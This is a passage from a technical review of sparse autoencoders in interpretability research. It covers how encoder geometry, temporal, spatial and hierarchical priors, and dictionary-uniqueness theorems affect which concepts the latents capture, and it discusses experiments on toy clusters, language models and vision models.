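The simplest experiment uses six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. Neighbouring clusters are 60 degrees apart, and their centres alternate between distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents on these points. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of the points it fires on that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's points that it fires on):

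F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster, which a flat boundary can separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on an inner cluster. They could not reach 1 on an inner cluster because the inner centres lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer centres, and any half-plane that contains a point inside a triangle also contains at least one of its corners. A latent that fires on a whole inner cluster must therefore also fire on an outer one. Firing on one extra cluster gives a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.67. Firing on two gives a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5, which matches the best score observed.

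SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters, but it also appeared to split one concept into two. All the designs could reach similar reconstruction errors, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the difference.

The TopK result fits the theory less well. The six clusters lie at different angles and have the same dimension, so they meet both of TopK's conditions, but its leading latents scored rather poorly on both inner and outer clusters. Hindupur and colleagues found that TopK could reconstruct all the data from just two perpendicular latents, because the data lie in a plane. A suitable receptive field therefore makes a good latent possible but does not guarantee that training will produce one.

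Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the same total variance but spread across 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, which for the 6-dimensional cluster happened at k = 8. The other designs used more latents for clusters of higher dimension and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly every cluster at most settings.

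The exact crossing point is less informative than it seems, because the experiment tried only powers of two for k and each cluster's dimension is two less than a power of two. The result also concerns reconstruction, not detection. A dictionary that always recognised the 126-dimensional cluster but reproduced only its centre would explain none of the variance inside it. BatchTopK also already relaxes the fixed limit that causes the problem.

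### Experiments with trained networks

The remaining experiments use activations from trained networks, but the concepts are still classes the researchers chose in advance. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and treated the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents had a perfect F1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. The comparison favoured ReLU and JumpReLU, because the researchers used their best results from a sweep of settings but kept SpaDE at the setting that had worked on the planted clusters.

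The last experiment uses DINOv2, a vision model, with images from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the best latents in every class, and its F1 reached 1 in four classes, including French horns and tench (a fish). Other SpaDE latents picked out parts of images, such as dogs' ears or church windows. But these dictionaries had only 200 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, whereas interpretability researchers normally use many more latents than dimensions. None of the four experiments includes a seed baseline, so it is unclear how much of each gap between designs would remain with different random initial weights.

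### One latent or several

Scoring a dictionary by its best single latent favors dictionaries that give each class its own latent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study what several latents can do together. They agree that a ReLU latent's receptive field is a half-space, but they consider the region of activations where every latent in a chosen group fires. This region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it can be bounded on all sides. They prove that a group of ReLU latents can separate a concept from a finite set of other points whenever none of those points lies in the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the concept.

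In the plane with six clusters, two latents would be enough to pick out an inner cluster. One latent's half-plane can contain that cluster and the outer cluster on its left, and the other's can contain the same inner cluster and the outer cluster on its right. Only the inner cluster lies in both half-planes, so the pair isolates the concept almost perfectly, even though each latent looks polysemantic on its own.

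Zhang and colleagues tested this on clusters they constructed and on real data. For a planted concept surrounded by others, one ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405 and seven together had 0.887. With TopK, F1 rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. On image embeddings from DINOv3, five ReLU latents raised the score for tench from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain was much smaller for sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, from 0.541 to 0.590 with three latents.

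So a ReLU dictionary can contain a concept that no single latent matches. But Zhang and colleagues used the class labels to choose which latents to combine. A researcher without labels, reading latents one at a time, would see only that a latent fires on two unrelated clusters and have no obvious reason to pair it with another. Some concepts, such as a ring with a different concept in the middle, can't be matched by any group of ReLU latents.

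For 12 of the 15 image and review classes, the best score across both designs came from a single TopK latent. These results still support the general claim that the choice of design matters, but TopK did much better than expected from the earlier experiments.

Any score based on human categories also has a problem in language models. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents that correspond to the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these latents closely matched the letter. Many seemed to respond to something broader, roughly "this letter near the start". Such a latent fails on F1, even if the network uses the broader category.

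### Concepts that occur together

In all four of the original experiments, the concepts are mutually exclusive. A point belongs to one cluster, a word in the grammar has one part of speech, and an image has one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that SpaDE itself assumes that concepts are separated in Euclidean distance.

These two points matter because the usual reason for using sparse sums is that several concepts can be present at once. Suppose "French" adds one direction to an activation and "legal text" adds another, perpendicular to it. Texts with neither, one or both then form four clusters at the corners of a square. One ReLU latent can fire on both French corners, because a flat boundary separates them from the other two. SpaDE's prototypes are drawn towards the data, so it would probably have one latent for French legal texts and another for other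 French texts. Ten independent concepts of this kind would form 1,024 clusters, which ten ReLU latents could describe. An experiment that planted concepts in this way might well rank the designs in the opposite order.

Hindupur and colleagues prove that codes whose entries add up to 1 can represent any data that the standard sparse model generates, if one rescales the data and adds an all-zero direction to the dictionary. This shows that suitable codes exist, but not that SpaDE's distance-based encoder would produce them. They present SpaDE as an example of matching a design to the data, not as the best SAE in general. Such matching is hard in practice because researchers often use SAEs when they don't know how a network arranges its concepts.

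### The argument from disentanglement

Hindupur and colleagues compare their claim to an older result about disentanglement, which means learning a representation where each number corresponds to one underlying factor in the data, such as an object's colour or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement is impossible from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

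The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a normal distribution of variance 1. Define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normal with variance 1, but each depends on both z₁ and z₂. A process that generates images from z₁ and z₂ can be rewritten to generate the same images from u₁ and u₂. More images cannot distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same images. The theorem extends this to any independent factors with a probability density, including those whose distribution a rotation would change.

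For SAEs, the theorem is a good reason to think some assumption is unavoidable. It doesn't follow that the choice between ReLU and TopK matters, because both designs already share two strong assumptions, a linear decoder and a sparse code. In the example, sparsity can distinguish the two descriptions. If z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, then u₁ and u₂ are both about 0.71. The original description has one active entry instead of two and an L1 penalty of 1 instead of 1.41, so it is sparser by both measures.

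In the same paper's experiments, the choice of method also mattered less than one might expect. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. All six methods were variants of one kind of autoencoder, and SAE designs may differ from one another more than these did. Still, if seeds matter this much, a difference between one ReLU dictionary and one TopK dictionary could easily be due to luck rather than design.

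### Tests on language and game models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the question in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The study shares two authors, Fel and Lubana, with *Projecting Assumptions*. It concerns concepts that vary continuously, whose activations lie along curves or surfaces called manifolds. For example, days of the week form a circle and years form a helix. The team sampled points in the space around the circle of days and recorded which latent fired most strongly at each one. As predicted, TopK divided the space by angle, while the L1 design divided it with flat boundaries. The encoder's geometry therefore has a visible effect in a real language model.

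A dictionary's design has a clearer effect on single latents than on what the dictionary represents as a whole. All five common designs spread each manifold over more latents than its dimension requires. Bhalla and colleagues found that the designs agreed weakly in their decoder directions but strongly in how their codes arranged the activations from one manifold. They argue that a mismatch between an SAE's assumptions and the network's geometry "does not by itself reject SAEs", because a code that allows good reconstruction must preserve the geometry in some form. SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in this setting, below the 85% that the team required for its main analysis.

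*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight dictionary designs on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. OthelloGPT is a useful test because many concepts are present at once (each square is empty or holds one player's disc) and researchers can compute the true board at every move. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents, of which 184 to 260 were active on average. The team labelled each latent with the facts about the board that it reliably predicted, then rebuilt the board from the labels of the latents that fired. The F1 score of the rebuilt boards ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across the eight designs.

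A gap that wide at similar sparsity is good evidence that dictionaries can differ greatly in how much they make readable, even when their concepts overlap. It is weaker evidence that design alone explains the difference, because five of the dictionaries came from an earlier project that trained on raw activations, while the other three were trained on standardised ones. The comparison also included only one dictionary of each design.

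Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the code shifts from one move to the next. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random illegal move as more suspicious than a random legal one. Raw activations scored 0.68. The best dictionary was a Gated SAE, which scored about 0.75, ahead of SpaDE. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Its latents fire in half-spaces, the same shape that failed on the planted inner clusters. But the detector measures distances across the whole code, so it can work well even if no single latent matches a concept.

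## Assumptions about time, space and hierarchy

Cao and colleagues' illegal-move detector compares the codes of successive moves, which standard SAE training does not do. Several groups have therefore designed dictionaries whose codes depend on one another, across the tokens of a text, across neighbouring parts of an image, or between general and specific latents. These designs find more of the structure they assume. But a penalty on abrupt changes will produce smooth codes from almost any data, so smooth codes alone don't show that the network represents anything smooth. Better evidence comes from running the same method on data that lack the structure, or from checking the codes against facts that training did not reward them for capturing.

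### Why the standard loss assumes independent tokens

For a text of T tokens, an SAE minimises

Σₜ ‖hₜ − Wxₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(xₜ),

where hₜ and xₜ are the activation and the code at token t, and R is the sparsity penalty for one token, such as the sum of the entries of xₜ. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this loss in terms of probabilities, building on an argument by Olshausen and Field. Suppose each activation is Wxₜ plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/2 in every coordinate. Then

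−log p(h₁, …, h_T | x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ ‖hₜ − Wxₜ‖² + constant.

By Bayes' rule, the most probable codes are those that minimise this quantity minus log p(x₁, …, x_T), where p(x₁, …, x_T) is the probability of the codes before anyone has seen the activations. The result equals the SAE's loss, up to a constant, if

p(x₁, …, x_T) ∝ exp(−λR(x₁)) × … × exp(−λR(x_T)).

A prior that is a product of one factor per token assumes that tokens are independent. Since every factor is the same function, the prior is also the same at every position. Under this prior, a "French" latent firing at one token does not make it more likely to fire at the next, and the expected number of active latents is the same at the thousandth token of a text as at the first. Shuffling the tokens together with their codes therefore doesn't change the loss.

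The prior still allows codes to depend on one another. If every activation in a French text contains the "French" direction, an SAE can fire that latent on every token. The prior matters more when an activation allows several explanations. In the toy dictionary with three latents, two pairs reconstructed the same activation exactly: "French" with "legal text", and "legal text" with "Quebec contract". If the previous token's code used "French" and "legal text", a penalty on changes between tokens would favour that pair again. The codes would then look steady, even though both pairs reconstruct the second activation equally well.

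### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues tested the independence assumption on activations from two language models. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, roughly the number of independent directions in which activations there vary from text to text. This estimate rose steadily along the text, so later tokens seem to need more latents than earlier ones. The estimate stayed nearly flat for an artificial signal designed to have constant statistics over time, so the estimation method alone does not produce the rise.

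They also measured how much of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, the share was up to 80%, far more than the 22% or so expected by chance for a random vector and 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

Lubana and colleagues prove that when activations vary locally in K or more directions, an SAE limited to K active latents can reconstruct them accurately only by using different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations. A researcher could mistake this switch between sets for a change of concept.

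### Predictable and novel parts

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes each activation as

hₜ ≈ W(pₜ + nₜ).

An attention layer computes the predictable code pₜ as a weighted average of the codes of earlier tokens, using the current token to set the weights. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code nₜ from the remainder, hₜ − Wpₜ. Under the new prior, only nₜ has to be sparse and independent from token to token. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this is still an assumption. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE.

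To test the method on stories, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 with clear boundaries between events. Predictable codes were similar for tokens from the same event but not for tokens from different events. SAE codes had little similarity in either case, and clustering them mostly grouped occurrences of the same or related words.

Another test used garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" looks like a noun but is the verb. Clustering the predictable codes gave the correct structure, while clustering the SAE codes gave the misleading one. The team also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the subject's code and the verb's code was almost the same in both sets for the predictable codes, but differed a lot for the SAE codes. Lubana and colleagues interpret the stability as a sign that the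 predictable code keeps both readings available until later words rule one out. However, a code that blurred neighbouring words together would also be stable, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the clustering.

In 1,000 chat conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through each conversation. Their paths scored about 2 on a measure of how much a path twists, compared with 25 to 30 for SAE codes.

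The smooth paths are the least informative of these results, because a weighted average of earlier codes would change slowly on almost any input. Event boundaries and speaker roles are better tests, since neither appears in the loss, but they still compare a code with no limit on its active latents to codes with a strict limit. A running average of an SAE's codes would be a useful control. If it separated events and speakers equally well, the learned predictor would have added little.

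An experiment that intervened on the model gives stronger evidence. Lubana and colleagues fed Gemma-2-2B a random walk over a small graph whose nodes were everyday words, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from context. They then replaced the final token's representation with that of another node. With the predictable code, the model's next-word predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine nodes. No other code allowed such an edit. This is a modest success rate, but smoothness alone would not make the model predict the right neighbours.

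The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, compared with 64–66% for the novel part. Much of what context predicts may therefore be nearly constant from token to token. The division between predictable and novel also depends on the layer and the training. In a deeper layer of a Llama model, the novel part made up most of the reconstruction, which the team attributes to the network discarding context it no longer needs. But the novel part also dominated in some training runs at a middle layer of Llama, until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. A researcher who sees little predictable structure therefore has to rule out a failed training run.

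Other temporal priors would divide activations differently. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level information stays constant within a sequence, so any two tokens from one text should have similar high-level codes. In a story with several events, this assumption favours what all the events share, while Temporal Feature Analysis lets the predictable code change from one event to the next. The two methods could therefore produce different but plausible "topics" for the same text.

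Codes can also be steady over time without a temporal prior. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) gave each latent a map of where it is active instead of a single strength. They trained on images of a handwritten digit moving across the picture, but treated every frame as a separate example. As the digit moved, the same latents stayed active and their maps shifted with it, whereas a standard SAE kept switching latents. This design has a prior, since it can use the same latent for a pattern wherever it appears. But its training never rewarded consistency between frames, so the consistency is better evidence than it would be if the dictionary had been trained for it.

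### Neighbouring patches of an image

DINOv2 divides an image into small square patches and computes an activation for each. A standard SAE treats these patches as independent, just as it treats tokens. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this is one reason a latent for "grass" is often inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn. They first checked that the activations have spatial structure. A patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of patches chosen at random from the same image. This is a good control because it keeps the image's content and removes only the layout.

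Their design, Spatial-SAE, writes the code of patch i as sᵢ + rᵢ. The smooth field s holds content that neighbouring patches share, and the innovation field r holds local departures from it. Besides the usual sparsity rule, the loss has a penalty for each field:

smooth: (μ/2) · Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

innovation: (μ/2) · (κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)

The sums of differences run over pairs of neighbouring patches, and the constant κ, which depends on the grid, keeps the innovation penalty from falling below zero. For an image with only two patches, κ is 2. Without the factor μ/2, the penalty for a smooth latent is 0 if it has strength 1 on both patches and 1 if it has strength 1 on only one. For an innovation latent of the same strength, the penalty is 2 − 1 = 1 on one patch and 4 on both. Smooth latents therefore tend to cover whole regions, while innovation latents tend to mark details such as a thin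 pole in front of a wall. The encoder estimates sᵢ from nearby patches, without using patch i itself, and then computes rᵢ from what remains.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial activations with 256 planted concepts. They report that it recovered the concepts better than the standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings, which matches the average over four designs. It did better in every comparison with TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% with JumpReLU and in 85.7% with ReLU. It reconstructed the data better than the standard SAE in every comparison with JumpReLU, but in none with the other three designs.

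The 288 wins overstate the spatial prior's contribution, because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the data as separate inputs in these experiments, while the standard SAE received only their sum. In further TopK experiments, a model with separate inputs and no spatial penalty beat the standard SAE in 98–99% of configurations. Adding a weak penalty improved recovery further in 96% of configurations, but a strong one did so in only 64%. The prior helps when the data contain the structure it assumes, provided its strength is right.

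On real DINOv2 activations, Spatial-SAE has to infer both fields. Mencattini and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined objects and regions. For each class, such as grass or ceiling, they found the latent that best matched the outlines and divided its F1 by the F1 of a linear probe for the same class. The table gives this ratio, the concept score, as a percentage, and the explained variance for dictionaries with about 16 active latents per patch.

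| Design | Concept score, standard | Concept score, Spatial-SAE | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2% | 41.4% |

All four concept scores rose by more than four points, while the standard deviation across five seeds was at most 2.0, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the gains. The scores also rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points on a second set of photographs with the same settings. JumpReLU's gain in reconstruction on the artificial data did not carry over to the photographs.

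Poorer reconstruction alone does not explain the higher scores. A standard TopK dictionary with 8 active latents instead of 16 also explained less of the variance (61.1%), but its concept score was only 58.0. Smoothing alone is not enough either. In a simplified version of the TopK model, applying the smoothness penalty to the whole code, with no innovation field, gave a concept score 6.1 points lower on average than using both fields.

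Most of what Spatial-SAE fails to reconstruct is detail that changes from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are not found in this detail. That may be true of the concepts people outline, but DINOv2 could still use the detail, and a comparison with human outlines cannot show whether it does. The outlines also somewhat favour the prior. People usually draw connected regions, so filling the holes in a latent's map can raise its score whether or not the network represents the region as a unit. One test would be to train Spatial-SAE on images with shuffled patches, since any gain that remained could not come from spatial structure in the activations.

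In the same experiments, a prior clearly imposed structure on the codes. Besides the concept score, the team measured region coherence, which is higher when patches in the same outlined region have more similar codes than equally distant patches in different regions. For TopK, coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9 in the main comparison. In the simplified model, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased coherence by a further 16 points (the median change) but cut the concept score by 43. Judging the dictionaries by coherence alone would have meant choosing the one that matched the labels worst.

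### Feature splitting and absorption

Designers of hierarchical dictionaries usually want to solve two problems, feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one, as in the earlier example of "bank". In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a narrower latent fires instead.

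A short calculation shows why sparsity encourages absorption. Let v be a direction for "tennis" and r a perpendicular direction for "racket", both of length one, and suppose that an image of a tennis racket has the activation v + r. A dictionary with the latents v and r uses both to reconstruct the activation, and their strengths add up to 2. A second dictionary, with the latents v and (v + r)/√2, uses only (v + r)/√2, at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has fewer active latents and a smaller total strength. The "tennis" latent in the second dictionary is inactive on every image of a tennis racket, so a researcher who used it to detect tennis would miss all of these images.

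Absorption need not involve a real hierarchy, though. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found a latent for roughly "s near the start of the token". It failed to fire on 682 tokens that begin with s, and on 306 of these a latent for the fragment "st" fired instead. But the "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which begins with e. Nearly all the absorbing latents overlapped with the broader latent in this way and were not subcategories of it. In such cases, the parent-child relationship comes from the researcher's labels for two overlapping latents.

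### Designs that impose levels

The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE discourage absorption. *HiPACE* (2026) writes the Matryoshka loss as

Σⱼ βⱼ · (reconstruction error using only the first mⱼ latents),

where βⱼ sets the weight of level j. Suppose the first level contains only the "tennis" latent. If it stays silent on the racket image v + r, the squared error at that level is 2. If it fires with strength 1, the error is 1. The first level therefore does better if "tennis" fires on rackets too, even when a later level has a latent for them.

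This does not guarantee that the first latent will be a pure "tennis" direction. *HiPACE* notes that such a guarantee requires further assumptions. Suppose half the tennis images show a racket and the other half a ball, with activations v + r₁ and v + r₂, where all three directions are perpendicular. The best single direction for reconstructing both is v + (r₁ + r₂)/2, which has a cosine of only 0.82 with v. With ten equally common objects instead of two, the cosine would be 0.95. The direction the first level learns therefore depends on the mix of examples in the data as well as on the general concept.

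Matching-pursuit SAEs create levels by choosing latents in sequence. The encoder picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Later latents therefore describe what the earlier ones left out. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs both did well on artificial data with planted hierarchies, but only matching pursuit could also reconstruct a more complicated hierarchy.

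Matryoshka also has much less absorption and splitting than other designs on the SAEBench tests for Gemma-2-2B. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not ensure the same useful latents appear in every training run. Neither design indicates which latent is the parent of which. Researchers have to infer this afterwards, for example from the similarity of decoder directions, but *Tree SAE* found that pairs chosen this way need not be hierarchical.

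### Tests of learned hierarchies

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares six dictionary designs trained on image representations from three networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. For most designs, the paper links two latents as parent and child if the parent is usually active when the child is. It then tests whether the child is more specific than the parent, whether children of the same parent are similar, and whether the activation strengths of parents and children rise together.

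A plain TopK SAE, which has no hierarchy prior, did well on the first two tests. On CLIP, about a third of its latents formed part of a hierarchy, and the groups were mostly sensible. This is evidence that related general and specific latents can appear without a design that enforces them. But the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent, and an active parent often had no active child.

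H-SAE imposed the strictest hierarchy of the designs, but its hierarchy was the least meaningful. It assigns every child latent to a parent in advance, so parents and children fire together by construction. Yet its children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no clear interpretation. If Grandien and colleagues had measured only joint firing, H-SAE would have looked successful. Matching pursuit tends not to activate similar latents together, so the procedure for finding parent-child pairs found none on CLIP. The dictionary may still contain general and specific concepts, because the procedure depends on latents firing together.

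The usual Matryoshka variant, which nests groups of latents, learned mostly abstract latents with no clear order from general to specific. The other variant, which nests the number of active latents, was the only one to produce a hierarchy with many latents below the second level. One branch led from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs. Both variants reduced ordinary absorption but still showed a softer form, in which a parent latent activates more weakly when its child activates more strongly, though both are active.

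The deeper hierarchy grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under a single latent. These look different, but captions for many of them contain the word "pool", so the grouping probably reflects CLIP's training on captions. Nothing in the Matryoshka loss would favour such an odd category, which makes it better evidence of structure in the network than a tidy one would be.

When a dictionary with no hierarchy prior shows a hierarchy, that hierarchy may come from the shape of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on twelve partly overlapping clusters in a plane, whose labels had no hierarchy. For each cluster, they took all the latents that fired on every point in it and found the region where those latents all fire together. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the regions for outer clusters covered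 only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Judged by these regions, the inner clusters look like general concepts and the outer ones like special cases.

A likely reason, at least for ReLU, is the same geometry that kept single latents from isolating the inner clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' experiment. A half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains clusters further out, but it can contain an outer cluster without the inner one. The resulting order from general to specific reflects distance from the centre rather than meaning.

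Some hierarchies in language models match meaning. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues paired each latent with the narrowest latent that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When the broader latent was fairly specific, 70% of the pairs matched a category with its members, such as news media with Reuters and CNN. But for 87% of latents, the broader latent fired on a wide range of tokens.

Grandien and colleagues compared their scores with random baselines, which rules out the possibility that any pair of latents would pass. But random pairs lack the nested regions that an encoder can create. Nested regions alone could be enough to pass the specificity test, because a latent that fires in a smaller region will usually fire on images that are more alike. A stricter control would train the same SAEs on data with similar geometry but no hierarchy, and count how many parent-child pairs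 the procedure still finds.

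## The view that good dictionaries converge on the same features

If a network has a definite set of features, two dictionaries that disagree about them are like conflicting measurements of the same quantity. At least one must have the wrong size or sparsity, too little data, or an encoder that is too simple.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in three steps in *From superposition to sparse codes*. First, they cite proofs that a network trained to classify well represents the variables behind its data linearly, so its activation for two things together is the sum of its activations for each. For example, they added a vision model's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activation for a picture of both. Second, sparse coding can recover the variables from the sum if few are active at once. Third, because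 nobody knows the true variables, researchers must check the result indirectly, assuming that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures.

The recovery step uses compressed sensing, a theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. If K of N features are active, recovering them requires an activation with more than about K · log(N/K) dimensions, times a constant. For a million features with 100 active, this is about 920 before multiplying by the constant, and activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions. Klindt and colleagues therefore suggest that SAEs may disagree because their encoders are too weak. A single-layer encoder provably cannot always find the best sparse code.

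### When a sparse explanation is unique

Compressed sensing assumes a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the data can determine the dictionary too. Call a code k-sparse if at most k of its n entries are nonzero. A dictionary W satisfies the spark condition if different k-sparse codes always give different activations:

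Wx = Wx′ implies x = x′, for all k-sparse x and x′.

When n is at least 2k, this means that any 2k directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The toy dictionary of "French", "legal text" and "Quebec contract" fails for k = 2 because its three directions lie in a plane.

The theorem states that, for any k < n, there is a set of N = k · C(n, k)² k-sparse codes x₁, …, x_N that is enough to identify any dictionary W that has n directions and satisfies the spark condition. If another dictionary W′ with n directions reproduces Wx₁, …, Wx_N exactly, also with k-sparse codes, then W′ has the same directions as W, up to order and scale, and its codes match x₁, …, x_N up to the corresponding reordering and rescaling.

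The proof uses k · C(n, k) examples for each possible set of k features. W′ has only C(n, k) such sets, so at least k examples of each true set must use the same set in W′. Those k examples span the same subspace in both dictionaries. Overlaps between subspaces then identify single directions. For instance, the plane of "French" and "legal text" meets the plane of "French" and "sport" only along the "French" line.

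Any training method that reconstructs these data exactly, with sparse enough codes, must find the true dictionary. But the data requirement is enormous. With 16 features and k = 3, N is 940,800. With 16,384 features and k = 32, there are more than 10⁹⁹ possible sets of 32 features, so no training corpus could cover them. This much data is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer's result needs fewer examples if the codes are random.

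Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the guarantee to noisy data, where the error in the directions grows in proportion to the noise. Their version also needs far fewer distinct sets of features and allows some extra latents. If there are 1,000 true features, each in two of the sets that the theorem uses, a dictionary with 1,100 latents is guaranteed to contain at least 900 of them.

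### Features that always occur together

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires that the sets containing a given feature have only that feature in common. A small example shows why. Let f ("French") and l ("legal text") be perpendicular directions of length one that always occur together, with strengths a and b between 1 and 2. Now define two mixed directions, also of length one:

p = (2f + l)/√5

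q = (f + 2l)/√5

Then every activation has two exact descriptions:

af + bl = (√5/3)(2a − b) p + (√5/3)(2b − a) q

The strengths of p and q are never negative for these values of a and b. Both dictionaries use two latents and have no reconstruction error. The L1 penalty is lower for the mixtures, whose strengths add up to only about 0.75(a + b).

Texts about French sport would help distinguish the two dictionaries. The original dictionary describes them with "French" and "sport", while the mixed one needs p, q and "sport", which exceeds the limit of two. But if legal texts still occur only in French, the data determine f but not l, because replacing l with another mixture of l and f would still require only two latents for every legal text. Categories and their members have the same one-sided relationship, since a member never occurs without its category, and this is why they are such a problem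 for uniqueness theorems.

### Why activations might be sparse sums

These theorems assume that activations are sparse sums. The proofs behind Klindt and colleagues' first step assume that a network has as many dimensions as there are variables, which rules out superposition. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) removes this restriction for classifiers whose correct label depends on many sparse variables only through a smaller number of linear measurements. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels require, its best possible representation is linear in the variables, apart from parts that the classifier ignores. If the measurements also satisfy the spark condition, the variables have a unique sparse solution.

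When the representation has fewer dimensions than the labels require, the best one is generally nonlinear, and the guarantee fails. The theorem also concerns the representation from which the classifier directly computes its output, whereas most SAEs are trained on earlier layers.

Even in Zhou and Klindt's simulations, learning the dictionary was the hard part. A decoder fitted with access to the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Without that access, dictionary learning reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

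### Agreement between training runs

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure how well independently trained dictionaries agree. Otherwise researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch and can't tell whether a finding depends on the seed. They measure agreement as the average absolute cosine similarity between features under the best one-to-one matching.

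TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80, well above the score of about 0.14 expected from random directions in that space. Paired latents that agreed more closely also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.71. Agreement rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. The overall score is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to maximise agreement.

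They use Hillar and Sommer's theorem to explain TopK's success. In a test with 16 planted features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true directions and the L1 SAE scored 0.63. Random directions would score about 0.6 in a space that small, so the L1 SAE had learned almost nothing about the features. But the theorem requires exact reconstruction and very broad data, so it can't guarantee that SAEs trained on a language model will agree.

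In other tests with planted features, agreement depended on dictionary size. With 160 latents for 80 features, the dictionaries scored 0.95 against the planted features but only 0.77 against each other, because different runs used the spare latents differently. Disagreement therefore doesn't always mean that a dictionary has missed the features. With only 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

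### Tying directions to real data

A structural prior can make dictionaries agree more. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

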